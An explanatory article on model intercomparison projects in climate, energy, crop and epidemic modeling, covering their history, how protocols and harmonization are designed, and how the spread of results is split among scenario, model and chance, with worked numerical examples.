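# Model intercomparison projects: comparing many teams' models to check individual modelers

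## What a model intercomparison project is and what it can check

In a model intercomparison project, several teams run their own models on the same scenarios and report the same outputs. Comparing the outputs shows where the models agree and how far they differ. Energy economists and climate scientists developed the practice from the 1970s on, and crop scientists and epidemiologists adopted it later. The results influence policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, gathered 1,336 emission scenarios for its Sixth Assessment Report. Of these, 937 came from model intercomparison projects, according to *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025).

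A reader of a single model's results cannot see how much they depend on the modeler's choices. Anyone who models the climate, an epidemic or an economy has to choose equations, fill in numbers that nobody has measured well, and pick data to fit. The modeler can vary the uncertain numbers and publish the range of results, but the equations stay the same. According to the overview page of CMIP, the largest of the climate comparisons, many processes are too small for a climate model to represent exactly, so every team has to simplify, and each does it differently. Comparing a team's results with those of a second team that made its own simplifications is therefore a check that the first team cannot run alone.

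### The terms, in one example

Suppose a health department asks five teams to project how many residents of a town of 100,000 will need hospital care for influenza next winter if half the town is vaccinated by November. The vaccination level is part of the *scenario*, a stated set of assumptions about outside conditions on which the projection depends.

A model's *structure* is its equations and the processes it includes. One team divides the town into children, adults and the elderly, while another follows every household. A *parameter* is a number inside the equations, such as how many people a typical patient infects. Teams can also get different results from the same model and the same data, and this difference is called a *team effect*. Two of the five might download the same program, but one might set its parameters to match the average past winter while the other matches the worst.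 One of them might also enter a weekly rate where the program requires a daily one. *Internal variability* is the variation a model produces by chance from slightly different starting conditions. A team that runs its unchanged model twice may get two answers because the first infections start in a school in one run and in an office in the other.

The five results together form an *ensemble*, and the variation among them is the *spread*. Ideally the department would have picked teams to cover every reasonable way of modeling influenza, but it has only the five that answered its email. Climate scientists call such a collection an *ensemble of opportunity*, a term that Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, trace to a 2007 article by Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti.

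### What the comparison can catch

Suppose the teams report 200, 220, 240, 260 and 900 admissions. The team that reported 900 may have mistyped a rate, or it may be the only one that included nursing homes, where influenza is most dangerous. The department cannot tell which from the comparison, but it now knows which model to check. It would not have questioned the 900 if it had seen only that result. The other four results give a rough idea of how much competent teams differ when there is no visible error.

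An intercomparison cannot detect an error that every team shares. For example, if all five teams assumed that this year's vaccine works as well as last year's, but the virus has since changed, then all five results are too low.

In 1982 an international project began comparing the computer codes that climate models use to calculate radiation. According to Durack, Taylor and colleagues in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, the codes disagreed about infrared radiation by some 30 to 70 watts per square meter when given the same cloudless skies. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the Earth's energy balance by about 4 watts per square meter. Each code had seemed reasonable by itself, and the calculation was textbook physics, which should be the least doubtful part of a climate model. But the comparison could not show which code was right, so the participants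 recommended testing the codes against observations, and a follow-on project set out to collect the measurements.

A comparison can also help show that modelers did not choose a result to suit a policy. In one comparison, US government economists found that their model's estimate of the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions was close to the average of ten models. *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* (Huntington 2021) cites this as evidence that the economists had not picked a low figure to favor the policy. Being close to the average does not show that the estimate was correct, since the average of ten models can itself be wrong.

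It is harder to tell how much uncertainty the spread captures. Because teams volunteer, nobody designed the set to cover the range of possible outcomes, so some climate scientists treat the spread as only a lower bound on the true uncertainty. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues add that nobody knows how far below the true uncertainty it lies. Observations give this concern some support. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) report in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have followed trends at the edge of the range of the latest complete set of climate models, or outside it.

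### Forecasts and scenario projections

A *forecast* is a statement about what will happen, while a *scenario projection* is about what would happen if certain conditions held. The influenza teams gave projections. If only a third of the town gets the vaccine and 400 people go to the hospital, that does not refute any of the five projections, because their condition was not met. If the department had asked how many admissions to expect, each team would also have had to guess the vaccination rate, and the actual admissions that winter would have tested that guess along with the rest of the answer.

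The same models can serve both purposes. In its fifth phase, CMIP added experiments that start from the observed state of the climate and predict the next ten years or so. Teams also ran these experiments from past start dates, going back to 1970 or earlier, to see how well such predictions would have done. For the long runs to 2100, by contrast, modelers receive a pathway of emissions or concentrations and calculate the climate that follows from it.

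The scenarios for CMIP's current phase fall into high, medium and low groups. van Vuuren and Ziehn (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the medium group as anchored to current policy, the low group as in line with international agreements, and the high group as a way to explore extreme risks. None of them is assigned a probability. Warming is uncertain even under a single scenario. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of teams that model emission pathways, notes that the new high scenario has lower emissions than its predecessors, but warming under it could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain.

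### A short history

Weather forecasters compared their models in the 1970s, but climate modelers at first made only scattered comparisons. In the late 1980s, researchers applied the same change in sea temperature to 19 versions of atmospheric models and found that the treatment of clouds accounted for most of the differences between their estimates of warming. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed in 1990. Every team simulated the decade 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, the same solar output and the same level of carbon dioxide, and delivered results in a standard format. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California supplied computer time, and many of the models simulated more than a single year for the first time. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues count 31 groups that had taken part by 1995, nearly the whole field, while Durack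 and colleagues count 27 model versions.

AMIP held the ocean fixed, so its models could not simulate climate change. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), founded in 1995, compares models that calculate atmosphere and ocean together. Its first two phases had 18 models and two experiments: a control run with constant conditions, and a run in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year. The third phase added scenarios of future emissions because the IPCC had approved its 40 scenarios only a year before its 2001 report, and most climate teams had time to run just two. That phase also opened the data to anyone, including students. Organizers then skipped the number four to match the IPCC's numbering. The sixth phase grew to 322 experiments.

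The seventh phase, CMIP7, is under way. *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar held on November 16 by the European climate modeling project EERIE, covered results from data that teams had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international program on climate variability, has scheduled a workshop for January 2027 to test the new runs against historical trends, ahead of a March 15 deadline for the IPCC's next assessment.

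Energy modelers started earlier. Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum began in 1976, after the first oil crisis, and published its first study in 1977. It brought modelers together with the officials who used their results and helped define the questions. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) lists seven studies the forum had started by 1982, on subjects from coal to the world oil market. The forum later turned to climate policy and to integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and climate.

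The Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP) brought the method to crop models in 2010. Two American hubs started in 2020 in response to the pandemic. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected short-term forecasts every week, and the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected longer-term projections under stated conditions.

The table compares these projects. The CMIP figures come from CMIP itself and are for its sixth phase. The range for the Energy Modeling Forum covers the global climate studies that Fujimori and colleagues list.

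| Project | Field | Teams or models | Scenarios | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP (1990) | Atmosphere | 31 groups by 1995 | One: the decade 1979–1988 | Climate modelers |
| CMIP (1995) | Climate | 132 registered models from 48 institutions | 322 experiments, some of them future scenarios | IPCC, national assessments, researchers |
| Energy Modeling Forum (1976) | Energy and climate policy | 4 to 19 models per study | Set anew for each study | Government agencies, IPCC |
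| AgMIP (2010) | Crops and food | 27 models in its first wheat comparison | Changes in temperature and carbon dioxide | Crop scientists, food policy analysts |
| COVID-19 hubs (2020) | Epidemics | Dozens of teams in the Forecast Hub | None for forecasts; a few per round for projections | Health agencies, the public |

### Insights or numbers

In their 1982 paper "Modeling for Insights, Not Numbers", Huntington and colleagues, early leaders of the Energy Modeling Forum, drew on the forum's experience to argue that a policy model should give its users insights, which matter more than the "precise-looking projections" it produces for any one scenario. They noted that preoccupation with masses of detailed output had kept large computer models from influencing important decisions.

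The forum's first study illustrates what they meant. It examined how much the economy would lose over the long run if energy became scarce. The answers depended largely on how easily firms can replace energy with other things, such as better machinery or insulation. A cut in energy reduces output only slightly if replacement is easy, but the harder it is, the more production falls with the fuel supply. The group used a very simple model to draw a curve of this relationship and plotted the large models' results against it. An official could forget every figure on the plot and still know that the ease of replacing energy was the fact to find out. Some participants from government later revised the figure their own models used for how strongly energy demand responds to price. According to Huntington, studies that tried to anticipate how energy markets would develop succeeded less often.

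The maxim "insights, not numbers" has limits. Governments sometimes need a number, and comparisons have supplied one. A US interagency group ran three integrated assessment models on standardized scenarios to estimate the dollar value of the damage from an additional ton of carbon dioxide, which helps determine how much a climate rule can cost and still be worth adopting. The estimates drew heavy criticism, partly because they depend on how much weight the models give to the distant future. Wrong numbers can also lead to wrong insights. A model that overstates how fast emissions would grow without any policy will overstate the effort needed to bring them back to a past level, so its lesson about cost will be wrong too. The maxim also makes it hard to prove modelers wrong, because they can disclaim their numbers.

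### Whose models, and which kind

The 937 scenarios in the IPCC's collection provide far fewer than 937 independent results, because one model run under many scenarios contributes many entries. The major global projects that Fujimori and colleagues tabulate had between 3 and 19 models each. Which teams took part also depended on connections and funding. The Energy Modeling Forum invited teams it knew, and EU-funded projects, which came to dominate in the 2010s, generally required a team to belong to the funded consortium. Fujimori and colleagues warn that European models and viewpoints may therefore have too much weight in what the IPCC assesses, and they propose comparisons open to any team in the world.

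CMIP is much more open, and critics object to the kind of model it favors. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that it has tied climate research to a single tool, the large model that couples atmosphere and ocean in as much detail as computers allow. Every major laboratory had to have its newest large model ready for each phase, which drew effort away from simpler models that may explain more. Open data also changed who analyzes a model's output. Before AMIP, these people had usually helped build the model. Now most have not, and they tend to treat it as a black box.

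To test this, the three authors examined 280 papers that used results from CMIP's fifth phase, published in six journals between 2012 and 2018. They found 98 that tried to interpret the models' results, none of which looked in detail at how the models represent small-scale processes such as clouds. Yet AMIP's founders had wanted comparisons to explain why models differ, so that teams could improve them. The authors sorted the papers partly by judgment, from titles and abstracts, and left out papers about only one or two models, where they say most such detailed work appears. Still, the sorting is unlikely to explain why they found none among the 98.

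CMIP's organizers have addressed part of the complaint. In the sixth phase, a team had to run only a small core of experiments and could choose among the rest, and one side project compared simple climate models with the large ones. The division of labor is harder to change. Dunne and colleagues, who designed the seventh phase, acknowledge that modelers carry most of the burden while the people who analyze the output get the credit. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues grant that CMIP has made climate research more efficient, since laboratories no longer each design their own experiments and data formats, but they leave open whether it has improved understanding of the climate. Comparing large models with one another cannot answer that question, because it doesn't show what the same effort spent on simpler models would have found.

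## Writing the protocol and running the rounds

The organizer of an intercomparison writes a *protocol*, which sets out the scenarios, the inputs every team must use, the outputs to report, the file formats and the deadlines. If its wording lets two teams answer slightly different questions, nobody can tell how much of the gap between their results comes from their models.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is a useful case because its coordinators repeated the whole process every month or two and later examined how well it had worked. The Hub ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*). *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2024) counts a 17th by April 2023 and describes how the organizers extended the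 method to influenza.

### The question and the scenarios

The coordinators chose each round's subject in discussion with state and federal health officials. Early rounds covered vaccine supply and measures such as distancing, and later rounds covered vaccine uptake and new variants. Round 9 covered the potential effects of vaccinating children. Rounds 14 and 15 informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages.

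Sometimes a policy keeps changing while the modelers work. The Energy Modeling Forum faced this when the Obama administration proposed the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut emissions from power plants. Huntington recounts that the forum asked teams to model a generic performance standard for the power sector, similar enough to the plan to be useful, instead of trying to guess the final text. He adds that a generic case is less likely to alienate officials, who may distrust a study in which their own policy does badly.

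From its second round on, the Hub picked two uncertainties and set each at two levels, which gave four scenarios. In Round 6 the uncertainties were how many people would get vaccinated and how easily the Delta variant spread. Comparing two scenarios that differ only in vaccination shows the effect of vaccination, and this design allows that comparison under each assumption about the variant. A third uncertainty would have doubled the number of scenarios every team had to run to eight. In June 2023, however, teams ran six scenarios and projected two years ahead, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

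The coordinators usually tried to set the two levels so that the true value would fall between them. They succeeded for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that Howerton and colleagues could later check. They also had to work fast. The projections were released an average of five weeks after the scenarios were finalized, with a range of two to ten weeks. The Omicron variant spread during Round 10, which the Hub never released because its scenarios no longer matched reality.

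### Round 13: what the scenario left open

Round 13, the first after the initial Omicron wave, dealt with the loss of immunity over time. The protocol fixed how long immunity lasts on average and the lowest level to which protection can fall, but not how protection declines to that level.

Suppose, for example, that the protocol says protection lasts six months on average. One team assumes that everybody keeps full protection for exactly six months and then loses it. Another assumes that people lose protection at a constant rate, so some lose it within days and others keep it for more than a year. Both teams follow the protocol, but after three months nobody in the first model has lost protection, while 39 percent of people in the second have, and a new wave can already spread among them.

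The Round 13 projections differed widely. Howerton and colleagues found that some models were very sensitive to the exact path of waning, even with the average and the minimum held constant. Besides the loose wording, a lack of data may have contributed, because few people were getting infected when the teams fitted their models.

The coordinators could have prescribed a single curve for the loss of immunity. That would probably have brought the results closer together, but it would also have hidden that nobody knew the right curve.

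### Which inputs to prescribe

*Harmonization* means making all teams use the same values for chosen inputs. When organizers harmonize many inputs, the remaining differences between results must come from the models' structure or from how teams set them up. The spread of results leaves out any uncertainty about the inputs themselves. When organizers harmonize few inputs, the spread includes that uncertainty but is hard to explain. Huntington compares harmonizing many inputs to running a physics experiment at a controlled temperature and pressure, which measures one relationship cleanly but does not show how much the outcome will vary when temperature and pressure vary too.

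In *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison*, Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2024) harmonized almost everything across four open-source models that search for the cheapest way to supply the continental United States with electricity through 2050. All four models used fuel prices, construction costs, hourly demand and weather from the same data tool. The teams also agreed on *configurations*, their term for the choices a modeler makes in setting up a model, such as how many weeks of weather to include. The paper argues that much of what readers take for differences between models comes from teams choosing different configurations.

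The work had three stages. The teams agreed on their assumptions before running anything. Then they all ran one base case, compared the results and looked for the cause of each large difference. Most of the causes were errors in the input data, settings that differed by accident, or small differences in how the models handled investment periods and the closing of old plants. In the third stage, they repeated the comparison over more scenarios and configurations. This required attention to units, since one model might need the full price of a power plant where another needed the annual payment.

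The models also calculated costs differently. To compare them fairly, the researchers took the power plants and transmission lines each model had selected and simulated each set separately in the same one of the four models, with a full year of weather. The total costs differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

Changing a configuration could matter much more. In the base setup, plants closed at a fixed age. When the researchers let plants close as soon as they lost money, about half of the country's existing coal capacity shut down immediately under current policies. Two teams with nearly identical models could therefore give opposite advice about coal because of one setting.

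The close agreement on cost is less impressive than it looks, because all four models are of the same type and minimize the same costs. Nor can it show whether the shared inputs were right, and one was wrong. Schivley and colleagues took their limits on carbon dioxide emissions from an earlier study, but for 2027 they entered that study's 2025 figure of 847 million tonnes instead of its 2027 figure of 494 million.

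The Energy Modeling Forum's 37th study, EMF 37, harmonized far less. Its main scenario required US net carbon dioxide emissions to fall in a straight line from their 2020 level to zero in 2050. *Net-zero CO2 by 2050 scenarios for the United States* (Browning, McFarland and colleagues, 2023) lists the other rules, including a ban on saving unused emission allowances for later years and a fixed value of 800 million tonnes a year for models that do not calculate how much carbon forests and soils absorb. But each team kept its own assumptions about technology costs and consumer preferences.

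Electricity supplied about 20 percent of the energy that American consumers and businesses used in 2020. *Evolving electricity supply and demand to achieve net-zero emissions* (Gao, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' projections of that share for 2050, which ranged from 17 to 63 percent.

The organizers wanted this diversity because experts disagree about future costs and behavior. But it meant they could not say how much of the range came from those opinions and how much from the equations. Inputs that teams choose freely also may not be independent. Gao and colleagues note that many American models, including several in the study, take their technology costs from the same government laboratory's dataset or use similar values. They warn against reading the range as a probability distribution or as the full range of possible outcomes.

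Harmonization only partly explains why one study found near agreement and the other did not. EMF 37 included models of the whole economy as well as detailed models of the power grid. The studies also compared different quantities, with one looking at the share of electricity and the other at the total cost of a power system.

Organizers can get the benefits of both approaches by asking each team for two runs, one with the inputs the team believes in and one with the organizer's. Suppose EMF 37 had added a run with identical technology costs and the range had narrowed from 17–63 percent to 35–45 percent. Most of the disagreement would then have come from costs, and further research on costs would have been worthwhile. If the range had hardly changed, most of the disagreement would have come from the models' equations or other inputs. It makes sense to collect the run with the team's own inputs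 before the organizer's numbers can influence it.

The second run takes more work, and a single set of numbers may not fit every model. Browning and colleagues found it hard to write numerical guidance that suited all their models. Eight of their 16 teams ran an additional scenario with more optimistic assumptions about buildings, industry, transport and carbon management. But the teams had wide discretion in applying the guidance, so the scenario was not harmonized.

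If there is time for only one run, the choice depends on its purpose. A hospital planner who needs to know how bad the winter might get should ask for each team's best case, because harmonized runs would give too narrow a spread. Harmonization is more useful for researchers who want to understand the models. A single team can already vary its own inputs, and *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that energy studies exploring uncertainty mostly vary inputs. It is much harder for one team to find out what a different model structure would have produced.

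### What the teams report

Each Hub team projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths for at least one state or the whole country, over periods of 12 to 52 weeks. For each number it gave 23 *quantiles*, which are values below which stated shares of the possible outcomes fall. If a team's 95 percent quantile for hospitalizations is 400, the team sees a 95 percent chance of no more than 400 hospitalizations, provided the scenario holds.

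Teams can produce quantiles whatever equations their models use, so very different kinds of models can take part, but quantiles discard information. Suppose a team reports one set of quantiles for infections if workplaces stay closed and another if they open. A reader cannot calculate from these the probability that keeping them closed prevents at least 10,000 infections, because it depends on how the two outcomes vary together. An organizer who needs that probability has to ask for it, and some models cannot produce it.

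Organizers may also want runs that serve only to show how a model behaves. In a study of natural gas, the Energy Modeling Forum compared a case of high economic growth with a reference case that had the same gas resources and extraction costs. Growth raised demand, so the price rose and producers supplied more gas. The forum used the changes in price and supply to calculate how strongly supply responds to price in each model. Huntington recommends such diagnostic runs because they help explain differences in the policy results.

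### Submitting twice

Hub teams helped refine the scenarios, then each fitted its model and made its projections independently. This keeps teams from copying one another, but they may still read the protocol in different ways. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for finding such misunderstandings, in which teams submit results independently, discuss them and then submit again.

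The trial concerned an imaginary American county of about 100,000 people whose workplaces had closed early in the pandemic. Sixteen groups with 17 models projected what would happen between May 15 and November 15, 2020, under four policies for nonessential workplaces:

- keep them closed throughout
- reopen when new cases fall to a small percentage of their peak
- reopen two weeks after the peak
- reopen at once

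For each policy, the groups estimated infections, deaths, the peak number of people in the hospital, the chance of a new outbreak, and the number of days workplaces would be closed.

After the first submissions, everyone saw all the results, but without names. Each team knew only which letter stood for its own model. Shea and colleagues withheld the names to discourage teams from deferring to well-known groups or conforming to the majority. An independent facilitator then led a discussion meant to clear up misunderstandings while leaving real scientific disagreement in place.

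The most obvious confusion was over the simplest output, the number of days workplaces were closed. If they stay closed for the whole period, finding this number only requires counting, yet the first-round answers varied widely. Some groups had counted from the start of the projection, others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. One had also adjusted for essential businesses and for how well people complied. In the second round all the groups gave consistent answers, and the count was 184 days.

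The discussion also exposed a flaw in one of the policies. In the first round, workplaces were to reopen when cases fell to 1 percent of the peak. In several models that never happened, so the policy was the same as staying closed. The organizers raised the threshold to 5 percent. They also based the definition of "peak" on a seven-day average of reported cases, so that officials could apply it at the time without knowing whether a higher peak was still to come.

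In the combined second-round results, staying closed was best on all four health measures and reopening at once was worst. The median estimate was 8,527 infections for staying closed and 48,100 for reopening at once. The organizers had hoped that the 5 percent rule would protect health almost as well as staying closed, with fewer days of closure, but it did not. The individual models mostly agreed on the ranking of the policies, but their estimates of infections differed widely.

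The trial shows clearly that discussion can remove misunderstandings. We don't know whether it also made the other projections more accurate, because no comparison group resubmitted without a discussion. Agreement on the days closed is reassuring because the answer can be checked against the calendar. If the estimates of deaths had moved closer together, the reason might have been herding, where teams move toward one another without new evidence.

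Each round took about a month, and the typical group spent 64 hours of staff time, though one reported 1,000. Shea and colleagues suggest that officials who cannot wait could act on the first round and adjust after the second. They also expect the pace to improve with practice, since the Hub later produced two emergency rounds on Omicron just over two weeks apart.

### Checking and publishing

The Hub checked submissions before combining them. In their later evaluation, Howerton and colleagues excluded 0.8 percent of the projections for breaking rules, such as those on how to express uncertainty. Such checks catch a missing quantile but not a plausible number based on a misread input. Schivley and colleagues found it especially difficult to tell whether a difference came from a model or from a parameter that somebody had overlooked or misinterpreted. In hindsight, they would have spent more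 effort checking how data reached each model. Organizers should also check results that look normal, because errors can produce those too.

After the checks, the Hub's coordinators combined the projections, agreed on the main messages with the teams, sent a report to health officials and posted the projections on a public website. Shea and colleagues published the anonymous submissions along with their computer code. They also had each group fill in a checklist describing its model and assumptions, so that others could look for the causes of disagreement.

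New projects no longer have to build all this from scratch. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for running a hub and combining and evaluating its results. It suggests that, with such software, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub could have started even earlier in the pandemic.

### Who gets to take part

The Hub invited anyone to submit, and thirteen teams took part at some point, with four to nine in a given round. Some had worked with health agencies for years, while others had built their first model for the pandemic. Yet most used the same general kind of model, which divides the population into groups such as the susceptible and the infected, and only two teams simulated individual people.

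Shea and colleagues leave open whether an open call or a hand-picked set of established models gives better results. They also do not know how many models are enough. Studies of expert judgment recommend 5 to 20 experts, but that range may not suit models.

Teams also need a reason to join. Huntington advises against putting the owner of a competing model in charge of the comparison, because other teams are more likely to take part if they expect equal treatment. He also urges the organizations that use the results to pay for the work. Most of the effort in the reopening trial was unfunded.

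Funding and connections have largely decided who takes part in climate policy comparisons. In 2025, Fujimori and colleagues proposed an open platform. Anyone planning a comparison would submit a summary to a central organization, which would endorse it if it seemed worth the teams' time. Their leading candidate for this role is the consortium of teams that model emission pathways. The organizers would then publish a draft protocol for public comment. Outsiders could question its assumptions, and a team whose model could not run the scenarios could ask for changes before it was final. Any team could then submit results to a shared database.

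Opening comparisons to more teams makes quality control more important. The proposal builds on three checks that some comparisons already use. Reviewers compare a model's figures for past years with historical statistics, check that totals equal the sum of their parts, and judge whether the near-term results are feasible. For example, a model should not show many new nuclear plants within a few years if nobody has planned them. The feasibility check requires the most judgment, because a strict reviewer could reject a model that correctly projects a sudden change.

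Money is the harder problem. Fujimori and colleagues acknowledge that countries such as China, India and Brazil may have too few modeling teams for a broad comparison, and that staff and funding are major obstacles to their plan. Publishing the protocol would let a team in one of these countries see early what the work involves and apply for a grant. But without funding, an open platform could still attract mostly the same teams as before.

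## Splitting the spread between scenario, model and chance

The teams' results differ because of different scenarios, different models and chance. Climate scientists divide the spread among these sources to see which one matters most for a given place and decade. This affects what to do next, because research can bring climate models closer together, but climate models can't be used to predict how much coal people will burn in 2060.

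Dividing the spread requires a measure whose parts add up. The usual choice is the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to picture because it has the same unit as the results, but standard deviations do not add up. If two unrelated sources have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their combined standard deviation is 5, because the variances of 9 and 16 add up to 25.

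### Hawkins and Sutton's sum

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, wanted to know how far better science could narrow climate predictions. They took 15 models from CMIP's third phase, each run under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario, which gave 45 predictions of temperature up to 2100. For each future year, they wrote the total variance as a sum:

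total = model + internal variability + scenario

They used only one run per model and scenario, so they had to separate the trend from chance within each run. They calculated the three parts as follows:

- **Internal variability:** They fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each run from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the wiggles around it as chance. This part is the variance of the wiggles, averaged over the models, and they assumed that it stays constant over time.
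- **Model:** Within each scenario, they took the variance among the models' smooth curves. They then averaged the three variances.
- **Scenario:** They averaged all the models' curves within each scenario and took the variance of the three averages.

They also gave more weight to models that had matched the observed warming up to 2000, but this changed the results little.

For the first decade, chance accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere, and near the poles they accounted for more than 70 percent. By the ninth decade, the scenario was the largest source over much of the globe, but not at high latitudes. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that most of the uncertainty about the next few decades comes from sources that climate science could reduce.

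They measured how much the predictions differ from one another, not how accurate they are. They point out that weather forecasters have found that the spread between predictions is rarely related to their error in a simple way.

### When models react differently to a scenario

The sum assumes that the three sources do not interact. But a model can be cooler than the others when emissions are low and hotter when they are high. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, added a term for this. They used *analysis of variance*, a standard statistical method for dividing variance among causes. If every model runs every scenario the same number of times, the total variance is exactly the sum of four parts:

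| Part | Average of the squares of |
|---|---|
| Scenario | scenario average − overall average |
| Model | model average − overall average |
| Interaction | the model's average in one scenario − model average − scenario average + overall average |
| Internal variability | a single run − the model's average in that scenario |

Suppose three models project winter hospital admissions for influenza in the town from the earlier example. In the low scenario most residents get vaccinated, and in the high scenario few do. The results are in hundreds of admissions:

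| | Low scenario | High scenario | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Model C | 4 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Scenario average | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The total variance is 8.92, the average squared distance of the six results from their overall average of 5.5. Both scenario averages lie 2.5 from the overall average, so the scenario part is 2.5 squared, or 6.25. The model averages lie 1.5, 0.5 and 2 from the overall average, so the model part is the average of the squares of these distances, or 2.17.

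Model C averages 2 above the overall average. If it were 2 above the average in each scenario, it would give 5 and 10. It gives 4 and 11, so it is off by 1 in each scenario. Models A and B are off by 0.5 in each. The interaction is the average of the squares of these six differences, which is 0.50.

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 6.25 | 70% |
| Model | 2.17 | 24% |
| Interaction | 0.50 | 6% |
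| Total | 8.92 | 100% |

Without weights, Hawkins and Sutton's method would combine the model and interaction parts into a single model part of 2.67. This is the average of the variance among the three models in the low scenario (0.67) and in the high one (4.67). The average doesn't show that the variance is seven times as large when few people get vaccinated, which is the winter the hospital most needs to plan for.

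The example has no internal variability because each model ran only once per scenario. Model C's 11 may have come from an unusual run. If each model had run twice, with results 0.5 above and 0.5 below the number in the table, internal variability would be 0.25, or just under 3 percent of a total of 9.17. Two runs are too few for a good estimate, though, because their average always lies midway between them, which makes them look closer to the model's typical result than they really are. Yip and colleagues note that with two runs the formula gives only half the true variance, if the runs are treated as a sample from infinitely many possible ones.

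Yip and colleagues still had to work with two runs per scenario, because only seven models in CMIP's third phase had at least two runs for each of the three scenarios. In those models, the interaction between model and scenario grew from almost nothing to about 5 percent of the variance in global temperature within two decades, and it eventually exceeded internal variability. One American model, for example, was relatively cool under low emissions and relatively warm under high ones. Yip and colleagues think the most likely reason for such differences is that models treat the same influences on the climate differently, but models can also differ in how strongly they respond to the same influence.

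### Measuring chance with many runs of one model

Fitting a smooth curve works poorly when chance variations last for decades. If an ocean happens to warm for thirty years, the curve will follow the warming, and the analyst will count it as part of the model's response to emissions. Running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions solves this problem. The average of the runs shows the model's response, and the scatter around the average shows the effect of chance.

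*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) compared seven large ensembles, each with 16 to 100 runs of a single model, with 28 models from CMIP's fifth phase and 21 from its sixth. For global temperature, chance was the largest source of spread at first, followed by differences between models and, from about the middle of the century, the scenario. The share due to chance fell because the other two sources grew, while its size in degrees did not shrink.

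They also tested the older method on a case with a known answer. They took many runs of a single model, treated each as if it came from a different model, and fitted the smooth curves. Any spread the method attributed to differences between models was therefore an error. For global temperature, the error peaked at about 10 percent of the total spread around 2020 and fell below 5 percent by 2040. For temperature in the British Isles, it peaked at between 10 and 50 percent, depending on which model supplied the runs. Using many models compensates for part of the error, and the older method remains reasonable for global averages, but for a small region it can greatly overstate how much modelers disagree.

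The share of uncertainty due to chance does not always shrink over time. Chance still causes more than 70 percent of the uncertainty about winter precipitation near Seattle at the end of the century, so perfect agreement among the models would hardly narrow that projection. The estimated share also depends on which model's runs are used. For summer rain in the Sahel in the first half of the century, it ranges from about 40 to 80 percent. Some of the models must therefore simulate natural swings that are too large or too small.

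The model part of the spread was larger in the sixth phase of CMIP than in the fifth, because the newer set includes models that warm more strongly. When Lehner and colleagues compared the two generations at the same levels of global warming instead of in the same years, the extra uncertainty about global precipitation disappeared. The newer models disagreed more than the older ones about how fast the world warms, but no more about how much global precipitation changes per degree of warming.

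### Newer splits

Researchers have since applied the method to climate models that learn from data. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these with five conventional models, which calculate the climate from physical equations. All ten received historical sea temperatures, so differences between scenarios added nothing to the spread. For monthly temperatures over land, internal variability was somewhat smaller among the AI models than among the conventional ones, at 2.37 squared degrees compared with 2.84. The variance between models was about a third as large, at 0.73 compared with 2.18.

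The AI models probably agreed closely under familiar conditions because they all learned the seasons from the same reconstruction of past weather. When the researchers made the sea 2°C warmer than in the training data, the variance between the models roughly doubled, although the estimate is imprecise. Some responses were physically wrong. One model, for example, cooled much of the land. The models' earlier agreement was therefore a poor guide to how far they would agree in a warmer world.

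Measured against the reconstruction, the AI models' smaller spread was too narrow, but the conventional models' spread was too wide by a larger margin. Landsberg and colleagues also warn that small samples inflate the model part of the spread, because an average of five runs still contains some chance. When they corrected for this, the estimates shrank but the comparison between the two groups did not change.

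*Uncertainty in wind and solar projections* (2026) divides the model part of the spread further. Projections for a single region often combine a global model with a regional one that adds local detail. The paper uses 31 such combinations to estimate how much of the spread comes from each kind of model. It does not estimate chance separately. It averages the results over ten years to reduce chance variation, but a substantial amount remains and is counted in the shares of the two kinds of model.

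### Uncertain parameters against different models

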